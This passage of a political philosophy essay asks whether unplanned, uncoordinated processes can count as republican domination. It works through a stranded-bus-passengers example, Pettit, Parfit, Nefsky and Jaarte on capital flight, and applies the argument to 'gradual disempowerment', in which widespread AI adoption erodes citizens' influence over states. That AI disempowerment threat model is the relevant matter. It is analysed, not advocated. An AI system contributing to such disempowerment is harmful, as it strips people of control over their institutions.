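However, the argument supports something weaker than the intent condition. People are at someone's mercy if that person can decide what happens to them, whether or not she aims at their loss. An official who can close a road without consulting anyone has the villagers at her mercy even if she closes it without thinking about them. Pettit seems to accept this when he discusses the state. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for public decisions, under which citizens should share control of the state so equally that those who lose, say because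 it builds a prison near their homes, have good reason to think they were merely unlucky. The test should rule out that the decision depended on an "ill or indifferent will", and an official can be indifferent to people without intending to harm them.

The argument from subjection to a will still clearly implies that the bus passengers are not dominated. No driver can decide whether the service continues, so the passengers are not at the mercy of anyone's malice or indifference. They could not reassure themselves with the tough-luck test, though, because it requires that they had a fair share in a public decision, and no such decision was made.

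### Someone to complain to

A claim of domination is also a complaint against people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and a complaint seems to need someone to blame. The 401 drivers who left while the bus was running are hard to blame, since almost none of them affected whether it continued.

Hayek argued from cases like this in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that it makes no sense to call the results of a market unjust, because nobody has acted unjustly in producing them. This is a plausible defence of the drivers, but it overlooks anyone who did not cause the loss but could repair it.

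Pettit departs from Hayek here. In his 2026 draft, he holds that people whose hard-earned skills have been made redundant by a new technology have a complaint against the state, as do people born with a limited capacity to earn a living. The state may have done nothing to cause their loss, but it is uniquely able to put it right. Pettit adds that there may be nobody to blame, and warns that searching for wrongdoers can distract people from rebuilding their institutions.

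That is a sensible account of what the redundant workers can ask for, but it weakens the argument from complaint as a defence of the intent condition. If a bystander can be the right person to complain to, a complaint does not require that anyone intended the loss. In passing, Pettit even describes the injustice in all such cases as "domination or dependency". He may mean only that poverty exposes people to domination, since he has just observed that others may take advantage of those who lack resources. The phrase is too brief to show that he has given up the intent condition.

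A defender of the intent condition could say that the two complaints differ. Someone with a master wants the master to lose that power or answer for its use. The passengers want the town to run a bus, which would be reasonable even if nobody in the town had power over anyone else. The difference is real, but it depends on whether somebody holds power over the passengers, not directly on what anyone intended.

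### Bad weather and human rules

Republicans often compare unplanned losses with bad weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically, although the way a society treats people can make their effects much worse. A critic may wonder why the source of a loss should matter if the loss is the same.

Pettit's account of agency suggests an answer. An agent can pursue a goal across changing circumstances because it keeps track of them and adjusts. A flood may block one road, but a hostile landowner can also block the next road when travellers turn to it. People can therefore plan around a flood in a way that they cannot plan around someone who is determined to stop them. The bus line is like the flood in this respect, because none of the drivers will try to stop the people who cannot drive from pooling their money to hire a minibus.

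Economic competition is a little less passive, because it can undo efforts to protect workers' jobs. If Hammer Co. kept its staff and its loyal customers agreed to pay more, its rival would have a reason to lure those customers away with a bigger discount. The pressure to replace the workers returns wherever firms compete for a sale, though nobody is targeting the workers. Marxist writers have argued that such pressure is itself a form of domination. A strict republican replies that the pressure has no will of its own, even though each firm that contributes to it does.

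The more common objection to the comparison is that people make and maintain markets. Unlike storms, property, contracts and companies depend on laws to exist in their present form. Republicans cannot easily deny this because, as an article on the University of Oxford politics blog explains, they hold that ownership presupposes law, if only the unwritten law of custom. Libertarians, by contrast, tend to see ownership as a natural relationship that laws merely protect. On the republican view, markets depend on rules that governments could change.

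The bus line also depends on such a rule. Somebody decided that the service would stop if fewer than 600 people rode it. If the threshold had been 100, all 900 drivers could have left and the other 100 passengers would still have had a bus. The passengers may reasonably ask why the rule was set this way and who can change it, which they couldn't sensibly ask about a storm.

This objection refutes the view that market losses are inevitable or nobody's concern, but it does not show that they are domination. People also build houses on flood plains and neglect the flood walls. Their neglect may be a serious injustice, but the water does not dominate anyone. In 2006, Pettit needed to claim only that an unplanned pattern, like a landscape, has no will of its own, not that nobody could change it.

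The comparison with nature no longer holds when somebody controls the rule. If the town council could cancel the bus whenever it liked, and the passengers could not hold it to account, they would be in the council's power even while all 1,000 people were still riding. A human-made rule therefore gives republicans good reason to look for someone who controls it, but they cannot assume that they will find one, because an old custom may have no author and a trading rule may depend on dozens of governments.

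### Different laws for different losses

Pettit's original reason for the condition was partly practical. A theory of freedom should guide what a state does, and the law deals with people who have power over others differently from how it deals with misfortune. A state can protect workers from an employer who can dismiss them for their opinions by forbidding such dismissals. Pettit compares laws of this kind to antibodies, which make people immune just by being present. Workers whose skills have become obsolete need something else, such as an income or training, because limits on an employer's power would help them little if nobody wanted to employ them.

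The bus passengers also need something other than protection from a master. No driver would have broken a law against deliberately ending the service. A law against switching from the bus to a car would work, but it would restrict 900 people to help 100. The town might do better to give 500 of the drivers a travel pass worth slightly more than the £3 a week that each would gain by driving. The passes would cost about £1,500 a week and prevent a closure that leaves the town £6,000 a week worse off, without reducing anyone's power over anyone else.

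In practice, the same law can address both intended and unintended harm. Pettit relies on tort law, under which courts award compensation for injuries caused by carelessness as well as malice. A legal right to public transport would protect the passengers from both a spiteful council and the drivers' unplanned departures. A legislator choosing between a prohibition and a subsidy needs to know whether one agent controls the outcome or hundreds of people each contribute a little to it. The absence of intent is some evidence about this, but the employer who moved her firm to save rent had no wish to harm her staff, and a law could still have required her to consult them.

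### What a strict republican can say about gradual disempowerment

A strict republican keeps the intent, agency and knowledge conditions together. On the 1997 account, firms that replace staff with AI to cut costs are competing, and they don't interfere with the public merely by doing so. On the 2012 account, people who lose wages and influence as a result lose resources they need to make choices, but nobody imposes a will on their choices by causing that loss. Workers replaced by AI are also close to Pettit's 2026 example of people whose skills a new technology has made redundant. All three accounts support the judgment that people have suffered a serious loss of options, but that this loss is not in itself domination.

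Someone who accepts this judgment can still regard the loss as worse than many cases of domination, because the intent condition determines what kind of complaint a person has, not how bad his situation is. A café owner who can bar a customer on a whim has a little uncontrolled power over him, but being barred from one café harms him far less than being unable to afford food, housing or a lawyer.

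The judgment also applies only to the combined process. If Davidson is right that a small number of people run the states and companies that matter most, some of them may know that they can take away other people's important options and may face no effective check. A strict republican can say that these people dominate others now, even if they never use the power and have no plan to disempower anyone. An official who uses an automated system to cut off a critic's income interferes on purpose, and the lack of a plan behind the economy's wider drift does not excuse that official.

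Pettit's answer to technological redundancy is harder to apply on this scale. He directs the workers' complaint to the state, which he expects citizens to control through elections, courts, the media and protest. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would weaken that control. The bus passengers can complain to the town council and vote against councillors who ignore them. People who had lost their influence over the state could still complain to it, but it could ignore them. A strict republican would call this uncontrolled power domination, even though nobody had intended to bring it about.

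## Could knowledge, responsibility or causation replace intention?

If a caretaker locks a library without checking that it is empty, the reader she traps seems no freer than if she had locked him in on purpose. Cases like this have led several philosophers to conclude that an obstacle can restrict someone's freedom even if nobody intended it. Their work suggests four replacements for intention.

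| What replaces intention | Someone interferes if they close off an option and... | An unintended case that now counts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | know that they are doing so | An employer moves her firm to save rent, knowing that one man can no longer work near his mother |
| Moral responsibility | have to answer for doing so | A caretaker locks the library without checking it |
| Causation | cause the loss, whatever they know or want | A driver's brakes fail and she crushes a bicycle |
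| Unjust harm | unjustly harm people who cannot resist | People alive now damage the climate for people not yet born |

Knowledge, responsibility and causation mostly entered this debate through accounts of unfreedom rather than domination. Accounts of unfreedom classify the obstacles that people face. Domination requires no obstacle, since a mild master can dominate slaves while leaving all their options open. A republican who wants to replace intention with one of these three conditions must therefore include it in the description of the dominator's power. For example, if knowledge replaces intention, one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to knowingly remove his options.

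Once the bus line has closed, anyone can look back for the people whose choices ended it. But anyone alleging domination has to identify someone who could have ended the service at will while it was still running.

### Knowing that the loss will follow

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick proposed that people intend every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. Suppose a man blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be delighted if the passengers survived, but he knows they will not, and a plea that he never meant to kill them would be absurd. English courts allow a jury to find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from what he did.

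In ordinary speech, people often agree with Sidgwick when the consequence is bad. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. Of those who heard this story, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help", only 23 per cent said the chairman helped it intentionally, though he cared just as little. The first result suggests that the everyday idea of intentional harm includes some side effects. But the gap suggests that people call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, so the word is a poor guide to what somebody had in mind.

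If knowledge were enough for interference, the house buyer who outbids her rival would also interfere, since she knows her bid will stop the rival from buying the house. If only the chairman interferes, the difference must lie in what each owed the people affected.

Even a driver who stops taking the bus when only 610 people are riding does not know that her departure will end the service, and it won't unless at least ten more people leave. The head of a firm that replaces its staff with AI knows that they will lose their jobs, but she does not know that the public will lose its influence over the state, because that depends on what thousands of other firms do.

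A weaker condition would require only that the agent could have foreseen the loss. This would include the caretaker, who could easily have looked round the library. But what people could have foreseen depends on how much effort they should have made to find out, which is already a question about responsibility.

### Having to answer for the obstacle

Stanley Benn and William Weinstein suggested in 1971 that an obstacle restricts someone's freedom only if another person could be responsible for it. David Miller developed the idea in "Constraints on Freedom" (1983), using cases in which a man is stuck in a room. He is unfree if somebody shut the door to keep him in, and also if somebody shut it without bothering to look. If the wind blew it shut, he is merely unable to leave, unless someone had the job of checking the rooms and neglected it. For Miller, someone can be responsible without being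 to blame. A judge who rightly sends a burglar to prison makes him unfree, but has a good reason for doing so.

In *Social Freedom*, Kristjánsson (1996) defends a broad version that he calls the responsibility view. He counts people as responsible for an obstacle if there is a plausible reason to expect them to remove it, even if they have a better reason to leave it in place.

The most persuasive argument for replacing intention with responsibility concerns respect. In *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, Hindriks (2016) accepts Berlin's point that deliberate restrictions are disrespectful because they show ill will, but argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. If a dictator floods a valley to make a reservoir without asking whether anyone lives there, the villagers have almost as much to complain about as if he had wanted to drive them out. Hindriks also rejects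 Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's defence of intention, which is that it fits Berlin's observation that people cannot make themselves freer by changing what they want.

Republicans have their own reasons to care about indifference. Pettit included negligence in his 1997 definition of interference, and he thinks citizens should not be at the mercy of an indifferent will. Responsibility therefore seems closer to the purpose of his theory than the other replacements for intention.

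Few people would ask someone who can drive to justify no longer taking the bus. She has no obvious duty to keep riding it, and she could truthfully say that her leaving almost certainly made no difference. But if the town council could run a smaller bus at modest cost and does not, then on Kristjánsson's test it is responsible for the obstacle, and the 100 people who cannot drive are unfree even though the council did nothing to end the service. A government that could tax AI firms, or require human officials to make certain decisions, but does not, would likewise be responsible for its citizens' loss of influence.

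This verdict is attractive as long as somebody can still act. But nobody can reasonably expect a government to remove an obstacle it can no longer remove. If gradual disempowerment left every government unable to reverse it, people might stop counting as unfree just as their loss became complete. A defender could trace responsibility back to the governments that failed to act in time, as Miller traces the shut door to the person who neglected her rounds. That would help the first people to lose their influence more than it would help their grandchildren, who might find nobody left to hold responsible.

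The responsibility view also makes judgments about freedom depend on judgments about duty. A libertarian who thinks nobody owes anyone a bus will conclude that the passengers are as free as before, while a socialist who thinks the town owes them one will conclude that they are less free. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to the passengers' freedom. Pettit wants to keep the republican definition free of such disputes. Still, his 1997 negligence clause already relied on some moral judgment, since people are negligent only if they take less care than they should.

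Moving from unfreedom to domination raises a further difficulty. The council may be responsible for failing to replace the bus, but failing to provide an option is different from having the power to take one away. If everyone who ought to supply something dominated the people who lacked it, a charity that neglected a village would dominate that village. A republican could avoid this result by counting only people who are responsible for removing an option, but that would exclude the council and leave only the drivers.

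### Causing the obstacle

Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer leave duty out of the definition of freedom. They defend what Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, calls pure negative freedom, on which people are unfree to do something if someone else makes it physically impossible for them. It does not matter whether the other person meant to do so or was entitled to. On this view, a driver whose brakes fail and who wrecks a bicycle makes its owner unfree to cycle home.

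This account covers a wide range of states of mind but only a narrow range of obstacles. On this account, a fine for speaking does not make people unfree to speak, because they can still speak and pay, whereas Pettit counts the fine as replacing an option. Defenders of the account can still count the cost as a loss of overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to a person. Someone who has to spend £30 a week on taxis can still go to the shops, but can no longer go and also spend that £30 there.

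Such a measure is useful because people who disagree about who owes what to whom could still agree on how free the passengers are. Other people's choices have made it impossible to take the bus, so the 100 who cannot drive have lost a freedom, whatever the drivers knew or owed them.

Gradual disempowerment is a less clear case. People who could no longer meet their basic needs would have lost a great deal of overall freedom. But people who grew richer while their share of influence shrank might be able to do more things than before, and so might count as freer. They could also still vote, even if their votes no longer affected anything. A theory that counts available actions can easily miss the loss that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

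Carter thinks that his account and the republican one, though they define freedom differently, lead to the same judgments about how free people are. Moen argues that this is true of Pettit's version, because the protection it requires also promotes overall freedom. The bus line looks like an exception, since the passengers have lost pure negative freedom although nobody has gained power over them. Moen could reply that Pettit would want the town to provide transport anyway, so that people have the resources to exercise their basic liberties. Both theories might then imply that the town should provide the bus, but differ on whether losing it made the passengers less free.

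If republicans counted accidents so generously, or joined Van Parijs in counting unknowing interference, they would make domination trivial. A bus passenger with an infection she doesn't know about could put everyone else on board in hospital. If the power to harm people in ignorance were enough for domination, she would dominate them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of problem "cheap domination", where a definition makes domination an unavoidable part of social life and therefore hard to treat as an injustice. Pettit's knowledge condition would exclude the infected passenger, but it would also exclude many of the accidents that distinguish causation from the other replacements for intention.

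*On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes, 2024) argues that accounts based on intention and accounts based on responsibility are both too narrow, and examines the idea that inability is itself unfreedom. A theory of domination cannot count every inability as domination, because a claim of domination is a complaint about other people. This holds even though a flooded road and a cancelled bus may feel much the same to a person stuck at home.

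### Harming people who cannot resist

People not yet born are an extreme case of people who cannot resist. They cannot vote against, bargain with or take revenge on anyone alive today. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, examines the claim that the current generation dominates future ones by causing long-term climate change. He distinguishes an "outcome" conception of domination from a "relational" one. He argues that either can apply coherently to future generations, but only if theorists make different choices about definitions and values than Pettit and Lovett do.

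The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Katz, gives an example in which Columbus sails round the edges of the Americas without landing. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the societies there, but it would be odd to call this European domination. Perhaps domination is the actual harm that powerful people do to those without the means to resist it. On this view, the harm need not be deliberate, and the two sides need never meet.

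This view implies that a master who never harms his slaves does not dominate them, yet republicans began with that case as an example of domination. Victoria Costa raises a related objection to any account that requires actual or attempted interference. Such an account would not count women as dominated if they avoid interference by ingratiating themselves, although having to do so is part of what is wrong with their situation.

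The bus passengers may also be able to resist. The 100 people who cannot drive could raise the £1,500 a week needed to keep 500 drivers on the bus by paying £15 each, half of what they would lose without it. They would have to organise the payments in time, and whether they should have to pay at all also affects whether the harm is unjust.

The outcome conception applies more naturally to people born after a gradual disempowerment. Unlike today's workers and voters, they would have had no chance to strike, protest or choose a different product. *What's wrong with the presentist bias?*, an article about how democracies neglect the future, argues for including future generations only in decisions that threaten to lead to their domination. Irreversible decisions to hand power to AI would be strong candidates. But even if the resulting harm were unjust, a whole generation would have produced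 it, and a generation has no way to make decisions as a group.

### The driver who makes no difference

It is hard to say what any one driver did to the bus passengers. Francis (2020) calls this the problem of collective impact, in which many people's actions together produce a morally significant outcome but no agent seems accountable for it. Francis's example is climate change.

The legal theorist Richard Wright proposed that an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the result. On the bus line, this test counts each of the first 401 departures as a cause of the closure and excludes the 499 that followed it. This seems right about causation, but it does not show that any of those 401 people did wrong or had power over anyone.

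Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one button makes, but this is a poor excuse for any of the torturers because together they cause agony.

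Parfit identified the people who together do harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This rule is difficult to apply to the bus. If everyone else had kept riding, any one of the 401 drivers could have saved the service by staying, because 600 people would still have been on the bus. But suppose the other 499 drivers were just as keen to leave. Then even if all 401 had stayed, only 501 people would have remained, and the bus would have stopped anyway. At least 500 of the 900 drivers would have had to stay, and Parfit's rule does not determine which 500.

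In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan asks what each person should expect her act to do. A shopper who buys a chicken probably changes nothing, but if the shop orders 25 more after every 25 sales, she has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 chickens. Suppose a driver knows that the bus is still running, but thinks she is equally likely to be any of the first 401 to leave. She has one chance in 401 of ending the service, which would cost everyone else about £6,000 a week. Her departure therefore costs them about £15 a week on average, while she gains £3.

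Mark Budolfson has objected that people often know they are nowhere near a threshold. A driver who sees 900 people riding can be confident that her departure won't end the service, so averaging over all 401 departures misrepresents her choice. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have left in her place. If another driver would have ended the service the next day, the 401st departure only brought the closure forward by a day. The average cost of leaving then falls to about £2 in total, less than she gains in a week. Such replacement is especially likely with AI, because a rival may take the customers of any firm that holds back.

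Julia Nefsky offers a different answer in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017). She argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome, even if it makes no difference, as long as the outcome might still not happen for lack of such acts. While the bus service could still be either saved or lost, each driver can help to save it by staying on the bus. Once the service has ended, the remaining drivers no longer have this reason not to drive.

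I find Nefsky's account the most convincing explanation of why the drivers might have reason to act together, but it does not make them interferers. Someone who could help keep a bus running has only a small influence on whether it survives, whereas a master can decide what happens to his slave.

### What a warning changes

Suppose that when 700 people are still riding, the bus company posts a notice explaining the rule and showing how fast ridership is falling. A rider who reads it and then switches to driving knows that she is joining a process that may strand her neighbours, and that 100 more people would have to leave after her before the service ended. If interference requires knowing what one's own act will do, the notice makes little difference to whether she interferes. If knowing that one's act belongs to a harmful set is enough, as Parfit's argument suggests, the notice has made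 her a knowing contributor.

Warnings about gradual disempowerment leave more room for doubt, because they are forecasts and informed people dispute them. Someone who has read both Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson may reasonably think that the worst outcome is unlikely. She then knows only that there is a risk. The law treats a person who consciously takes an unjustified risk as reckless, which is less culpable than intending the harm but more culpable than failing to notice the risk. Whether an adopter is reckless depends on how likely the harm is, how much her own choice adds to it and how good her reasons are.

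If only actual knowledge counted, people could avoid responsibility by not reading warnings. Asking what they should have known removes the incentive to stay ignorant, but the answer varies from person to person. A company that develops leading AI systems can reasonably be expected to study what the spread of those systems might do to the state, while a shopkeeper choosing accounting software cannot.

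A warning could also affect the outcome by helping drivers agree on who will stay, or by persuading them that the bus is doomed and that they should buy cars while prices are low. But unless it leads people to organise, it mainly affects what they are responsible for and does little to increase what any one of them can do.

### Whether a weaker condition would be enough

Replacing intention with responsibility would barely change who dominates whom, because people who can close off an option carelessly can usually do so on purpose too. But it would allow republicans to call it interference when an official carelessly closes a road.

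A single driver has no comparable power, and weakening the intent condition does not give her control over the bus.

A large customer could have that control. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 riders are pupils whose school pays their fares and could move them all to its own minibuses. That would leave 550 riders, and the service would end. The school can act as one agent, and it knows the rule. If nothing checks its decision, even a strict republican has reason to say the school dominates the passengers who depend on the bus, since it could withdraw the pupils just to hurt those passengers. If it withdraws the pupils to save money, the strict republican will say that it has not interfered. Someone who uses responsibility as the test could say that it has, if the school had a duty to consider the other passengers.

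Some contributors to gradual disempowerment may be like the school. A government that replaces most of its civil service with AI, or a firm that supplies the systems a whole industry depends on, might be able to remove important options by itself. A weaker intent condition would let republicans treat an unintended loss caused by one of these agents as interference, but not a loss caused by the combined effect of thousands of smaller adopters.

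A republican could try to include the smaller adopters by also weakening the idea of power, so that being able to contribute to a loss was enough. Every driver would then dominate the people who cannot drive. Those people would also dominate the drivers, because their own fares count towards the 600 and they too could stop riding. Almost anyone who shopped, changed jobs or moved house would dominate somebody, so the account would again count too many people as dominators.

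Together, the 900 drivers have the power to end the service. But they have no shared aim and no procedure for making decisions, and most have never met. Under the agency condition, such a crowd cannot dominate anyone, whatever its members intend, know or are responsible for.

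## Can people who never coordinate dominate as a crowd?

Whatever a person wants to do, some set of other people could stop her if they all decided to. Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, used this fact to object to republicanism. If a group can dominate someone without using its power, and every possible coalition counts as a group, then coalitions always dominate everyone, including kings and presidents.

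This is another way in which domination becomes too easy to establish. Any 401 of the bus line's 1,000 riders could end the service by agreeing to stay at home, so the line has an enormous number of these coalitions. Republicans therefore need a way to distinguish a group that has power from a set of people who might one day acquire it.

### When a group is ready to act

Christian List and Pettit proposed in 2011 that a group can dominate only if it is organised as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor whose students could stop her from teaching if they all chose to. They may all wish she would leave, but this does not make them an agent. She has reason to worry if they have agreed to drive her from campus after one more surprise quiz.

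Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, replied that republicans cannot accept such a strict rule, because they rely on citizens to resist a government that abuses its power, and citizens who take to the streets are not organised as an agent. Simpson calls such a group a team. Its members act together on a particular occasion, as in a consumer boycott, without a lasting procedure for making decisions. Most of the time citizens are not resisting anything, so they are only a potential team. Simpson argues that if a potential team has the power to restrain a government, then other potential teams have the power to attack any individual they like.

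In Simpson's main example, any two of three masters can overpower a slave, but none can do it alone. Suppose one master wants to attack and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is safe only while both of them stay kind, so Simpson concludes that they dominate him. Now suppose the first master becomes kind too. Two masters would then have to turn against the slave instead of one, but he still has reason to keep all three happy. Simpson compares him to a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well after his neighbours have sincerely given up caste prejudice. Only the neighbours' convictions protect the Dalit, and republicans have always said that a master's good intentions are not enough.

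Simpson considers a possible solution, based on a test that Niko Kolodny suggested on republicans' behalf without endorsing it. The test is whether one person who decided to interfere would succeed if everyone else's intentions stayed the same. One of three masters would fail if the other two were kind, and a driver who wanted to end the bus service would fail while 900 people were riding.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that a group with no formal organisation can dominate someone, but deny that people have this power merely because they could cooperate. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her together. Two neighbours who would each like to attack her cannot do it until each knows that the other is willing and they have some idea of where and when to meet. Finding out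 who is willing is risky, since a neighbour who raises the subject with the wrong person may end up isolated.

People can satisfy these conditions without holding a meeting. In the segregated American South, the white customers in a café might all know that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the others would help force him out. If so, they dominate him before anyone speaks. In a later book, Lovett calls such a group a latent team, meaning that its members have already solved their coordination problem or are about to.

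Citizens can be a latent team against an abusive government if protesters know that others will support them. They are not a latent team against a random neighbour, because anyone who tried to organise an attack on him would probably be condemned. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may lose their power over the government if it intimidates them or they become too indifferent to politics to join a protest. Losing power through indifference resembles the cultural side of gradual disempowerment.

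This reply deals with most possible coalitions, but it has an awkward consequence for the slave with three kind masters. They could easily make a plan, so he has good reason to fear and flatter them, yet under it they do not dominate him until they are poised to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept this and compare the eyeball test to checking whether a child's measles spots have gone. The check can show that a child who had measles has recovered, but spots can have other causes. Likewise, a person's reasons to fear others show that they dominate him only if they already have the power to interfere.

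The drivers on the bus line are what Lovett and Pettit call a multitude, like shoppers whose separate purchases affect prices, and not a latent team. If 500 drivers joined a group chat, and each came to know that the others would follow any suggestion to quit together on Monday, they would become a latent team and control the service even if nobody made the suggestion. The leaders of a few dozen AI companies and governments could reach such an understanding more easily than 500 commuters, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require one.

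### Two polluters and a fisherman

Jaarte argues in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* that people may be able to dominate someone without forming even a latent team. In his example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from a fisherman, Bart. Neither plant's waste would harm the fish by itself, but together they form a poison. Each owner separately tells Bart that they will hold back their waste only if he pays the $1,000 a month it costs to dispose of it. Bart needs his catch and has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them. Alice and Andy have no shared plan and may not even know about each other.

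Jaarte calls a crowd of people who never coordinate a "diffuse collective", a term he takes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. People already talk about such groups as if the groups themselves acted. If a crowd rushes out of a building during a fire alarm and a wheelchair user is hurt, it is natural to say "the mob" trampled someone, even though the mob had no plan and perhaps none of its members is to blame.

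On Jaarte's definition, an identifiable diffuse collective dominates a person if and only if its members share a behavioural propensity that constitutes uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties.

| Clause | What it requires | In the river case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared propensity | Given what each member wants and believes, it would be rational for them all to respond to a trigger in the same way | Each owner will dump waste unless Bart pays |
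| Identifiable | The behaviour fits a category that the public already uses | Pollution |
| Interference | Together, the members change what someone else can rationally do | Bart can no longer fish without paying |
| Uncontrolled | The person affected cannot force enough members to consider his interests | Bart has no hold over either owner |
| Unequal power | He cannot do the same sort of thing to them | Bart cannot threaten their basic liberties |
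| Basic liberties | The interference threatens what a person needs to function in their society | Bart could lose his living |

The definition drops both the intent condition and the agency condition. Andy does not want Bart to pay Alice, but his own demand helps make Bart do it. Not every member of the collective has to act on the propensity. The public category requirement keeps the collective from including everyone who contributed, such as the customers who keep the chemical plants in business. The unequal power requirement excludes people who depend on one another equally, since otherwise any complex economy would be full of domination.

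Jaarte calls Bart's situation "domination" because of its effect on his standing. Republicans object even to domination by someone who does nothing wrong, because exposure to unchecked power damages a person's standing as an equal, and with it the person's self-respect. Bart's living depends on two people he cannot hold to account, and he has to satisfy at least one of them. If Alice and Andy formed a single group agent, republicans would agree that it dominated him. Jaarte asks what difference that would make to Bart, who would have the same options either way.

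Coordination could make a large difference. While the owners act separately, Bart can pay Andy instead if Alice raises her price to $2,000 or insists that he take off his cap when she passes. If the owners joined forces, they could demand both the money and the deference, up to the point where Bart would rather give up fishing. His options might be the same on the day they joined forces, but the owners would have more power to worsen those options, which is the kind of power republicans care about.

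Each owner also has the power to interfere with Bart, given what the other is doing. Suppose Andy will dump his waste unless Bart pays him. Andy's waste is harmless without Alice's, so Alice can decide whether Bart fishes for free or has to pay $1,000 a month. Andy can do the same to Bart as long as Alice is making her demand. Pettit counts attaching a cost to an option as interference. Under his knowledge condition, the owners might still not count as dominating Bart if neither knows about the other. But anyone who feels that Bart has a master may be responding to what each owner can do to him, rather than to a power that only the pair has.

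A harder test would have 1,000 plants along the river, with the fish dying only if at least 600 dump their waste. Bart would have to pay 401 owners not to dump, and no single owner could save or ruin his catch. He is worse off than before, since he cannot pay enough owners to protect it. But he has no one to please, and it is less natural to say that he has a master.

### Why only actual behaviour counts

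Jaarte also has to avoid the coalition problem. If people dominated someone whenever they could develop a harmful propensity, almost any crowd would dominate almost everyone, so he counts only propensities that people actually have. A kind master is still one agent who could interfere at will, but a thousand investors with no tendency in common are not a collective that could hold a power.

A crowd's power can go unused because others avoid provoking it or because its members no longer want to use it, and Jaarte's definition treats these cases differently. Investors who would move their money abroad if taxes rose can dominate citizens even when no government dares to raise taxes, because the expectation that they would do so already affects what it makes sense to vote for. But if the investors become patriotic and willing to pay higher taxes, the definition implies that they stop dominating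 anyone, although no law has changed and their patriotism may not last. No republican would accept that a master stops dominating because he has had a change of heart.

Jaarte accepts that domination by a crowd is therefore only a kind of negative unfreedom, the sort Berlin described, and this does not trouble him because he is not offering a complete theory of freedom. But it weakens his reason for calling the crowd's power domination. He argues that the crowd's victims suffer the same damage to their standing as a master's victims do, and a master causes that damage even if he would never interfere. Citizens who rely on their investors' patriotism seem similarly exposed. Either these citizens suffer the damage and the definition overlooks it, or a crowd affects people's standing differently from a master.

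### Investors who would leave

Jaarte developed his account to explain capital flight. For example, a newly elected government might promise to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen unions. Hundreds of investors, without coordinating, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. One investor leaving would matter little, but if enough of them left there would be a recession, so the government abandons its programme. Jaarte cites François Mitterrand's government in France, which came to power in 1981 and reversed many of its economic policies, largely because of capital flight. He also says that fear of losing capital was a key reason most OECD countries cut taxes between 1986 and 1990.

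The investors can take away jobs and tax revenue, and they can use this economic power in politics too. Jaarte compares them to a landlord in a country without secret ballots, who can tell a tenant with nowhere else to live how to vote. The threat works even on people who would have kept their jobs. If a recession would ruin 30 per cent of citizens and nobody knows which ones, every citizen has reason to oppose any policy that might cause a recession.

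Ordinary citizens have no comparable threat. Workers can move abroad, but less easily than money can, and strikes and boycotts mostly help people who work in key industries or have money to spend. Jaarte does not think every form of capitalism must have this problem. Governments could restrict the movement of capital, or agree on common policies so that investors had less to gain by leaving.

Cordelli (2026) argues in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* that investors may have too little in common to form even a diffuse collective. Some have invested in renewable energy and would gain from climate policies that drive others away. Jaarte can answer that the collective includes only those who would leave. Another of Cordelli's objections is harder to answer. If investors must cut labour costs to survive competition, workers are not subject to the investors' whims, because competition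 constrains both groups.

Jaarte considers a similar objection. A firm in a high-tax country may lose its customers to a foreign rival that can spend more on machinery and skilled staff. If the country would then have a recession whether or not investors fled, their threat to leave seems to take nothing away from anyone. Jaarte replies that many markets are less competitive than this, and that it is hard to separate investors who have to leave from those who would merely profit by leaving. He adds that capital flight gives the government less time to respond, because capital can leave very quickly while firms losing to foreign rivals can hold on for a while. Even if both recessions would be equally quick and severe, he thinks it matters which one happens, just as a murderer has still killed his victim if someone else would have done it a second later.

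Jaarte thinks that when investors cause a recession by leaving, citizens receive the message that investors are entitled to bring down the economy unless they get their way. But in that last reply, Jaarte concedes that citizens need not receive any such message when a recession results from the separate behaviour of millions of firms, consumers and voters. Such diffuse pressure could limit everyone's freedom equally without damaging anyone's standing, in which case it would not be domination.

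### Do the drivers dominate the people who cannot drive?

The bus line fits most of Jaarte's clauses well. It was rational for each of the 900 drivers to leave the bus unless someone made up the £3 a week, and commuting by car is a category everyone recognises. Members of a collective need not act on their shared propensity, so this one includes the 499 drivers who were still riding when the service ended. The drivers' behaviour changed what the other 100 passengers could do, and those passengers had no way to force 500 drivers to consider them. They could have paid the drivers to stay, but that doesn't distinguish their case from Bart's, since he can also pay Alice and objects to having to.

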